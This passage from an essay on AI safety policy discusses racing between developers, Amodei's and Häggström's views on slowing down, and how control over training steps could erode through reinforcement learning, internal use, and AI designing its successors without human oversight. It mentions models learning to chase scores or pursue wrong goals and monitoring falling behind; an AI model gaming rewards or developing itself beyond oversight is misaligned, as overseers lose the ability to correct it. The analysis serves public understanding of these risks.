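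### Competition and research inside the laboratory

Each of these measures binds only the company that adopts it, but one company may be enough to cross a threshold. If five developers each had an independent 95% chance of stopping in time, the chance of all five stopping would be only 77%. In a close race their decisions aren't independent, because a company that stops has to worry that the others will continue. Amodei favours slowing down but calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

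The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares this to driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog. He thinks that cutting the speed from 90 to 50 km/h isn't enough when the driver has no idea where the edge is, and that Anthropic's 14-day waits amount to slowing only to 85. He supposes that self-improving AI might need six more generations to reach a dangerous level, in which case the waits would add 84 days.

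In his example, slowing down saves the driver only if the driver can see at least as far as the car's reduced braking distance. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so slowing to 50 km/h shortens it by more than two thirds. Similarly, a slower pace makes AI development safer if developers use the extra time to learn where the threshold is or to get better at responding. If they do neither, they will cross the same threshold later.

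The boundaries between training steps may also become less clear. A developer can keep training an existing model with reinforcement learning, so its abilities can rise without a new pretraining run that could be delayed. Kaplan warns that a limit on pretraining could push companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, in which badly designed rewards can directly teach a model to chase scores or pursue the wrong goals. Premise 2 depends on having a point at which to test, and tests required only before release may miss much of the change.

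Use inside the company creates a similar gap. Long before customers see a new model, it can write code and run experiments for its successor. Amodei's proposed law would therefore require risk assessments for internal training and use as well as for release. Anthropic has postponed the full internal deployment of one of its frontier models, which suggests the company takes the risk seriously.

The control argument is weakest at the threshold that worries many of these writers most, which is AI designing its successors without human oversight. Developers would then no longer choose the training steps, and premise 1 would be false. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic staff said in June that AI had not crossed that threshold but could do so sooner than most institutions are prepared for.

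Developers could lose some control earlier than that. Pachocki thinks that AI could produce a sudden series of fundamental advances in pretraining as early as 2027, much as it did in mathematics, and that alignment and monitoring probably won't advance fast enough for developers to use all of that acceleration safely. A company would still approve each training run, but if the new methods worked far better than anyone had predicted, a run of the usual size and cost would be a much larger step, like the mistaken bottle at Wood River Junction.
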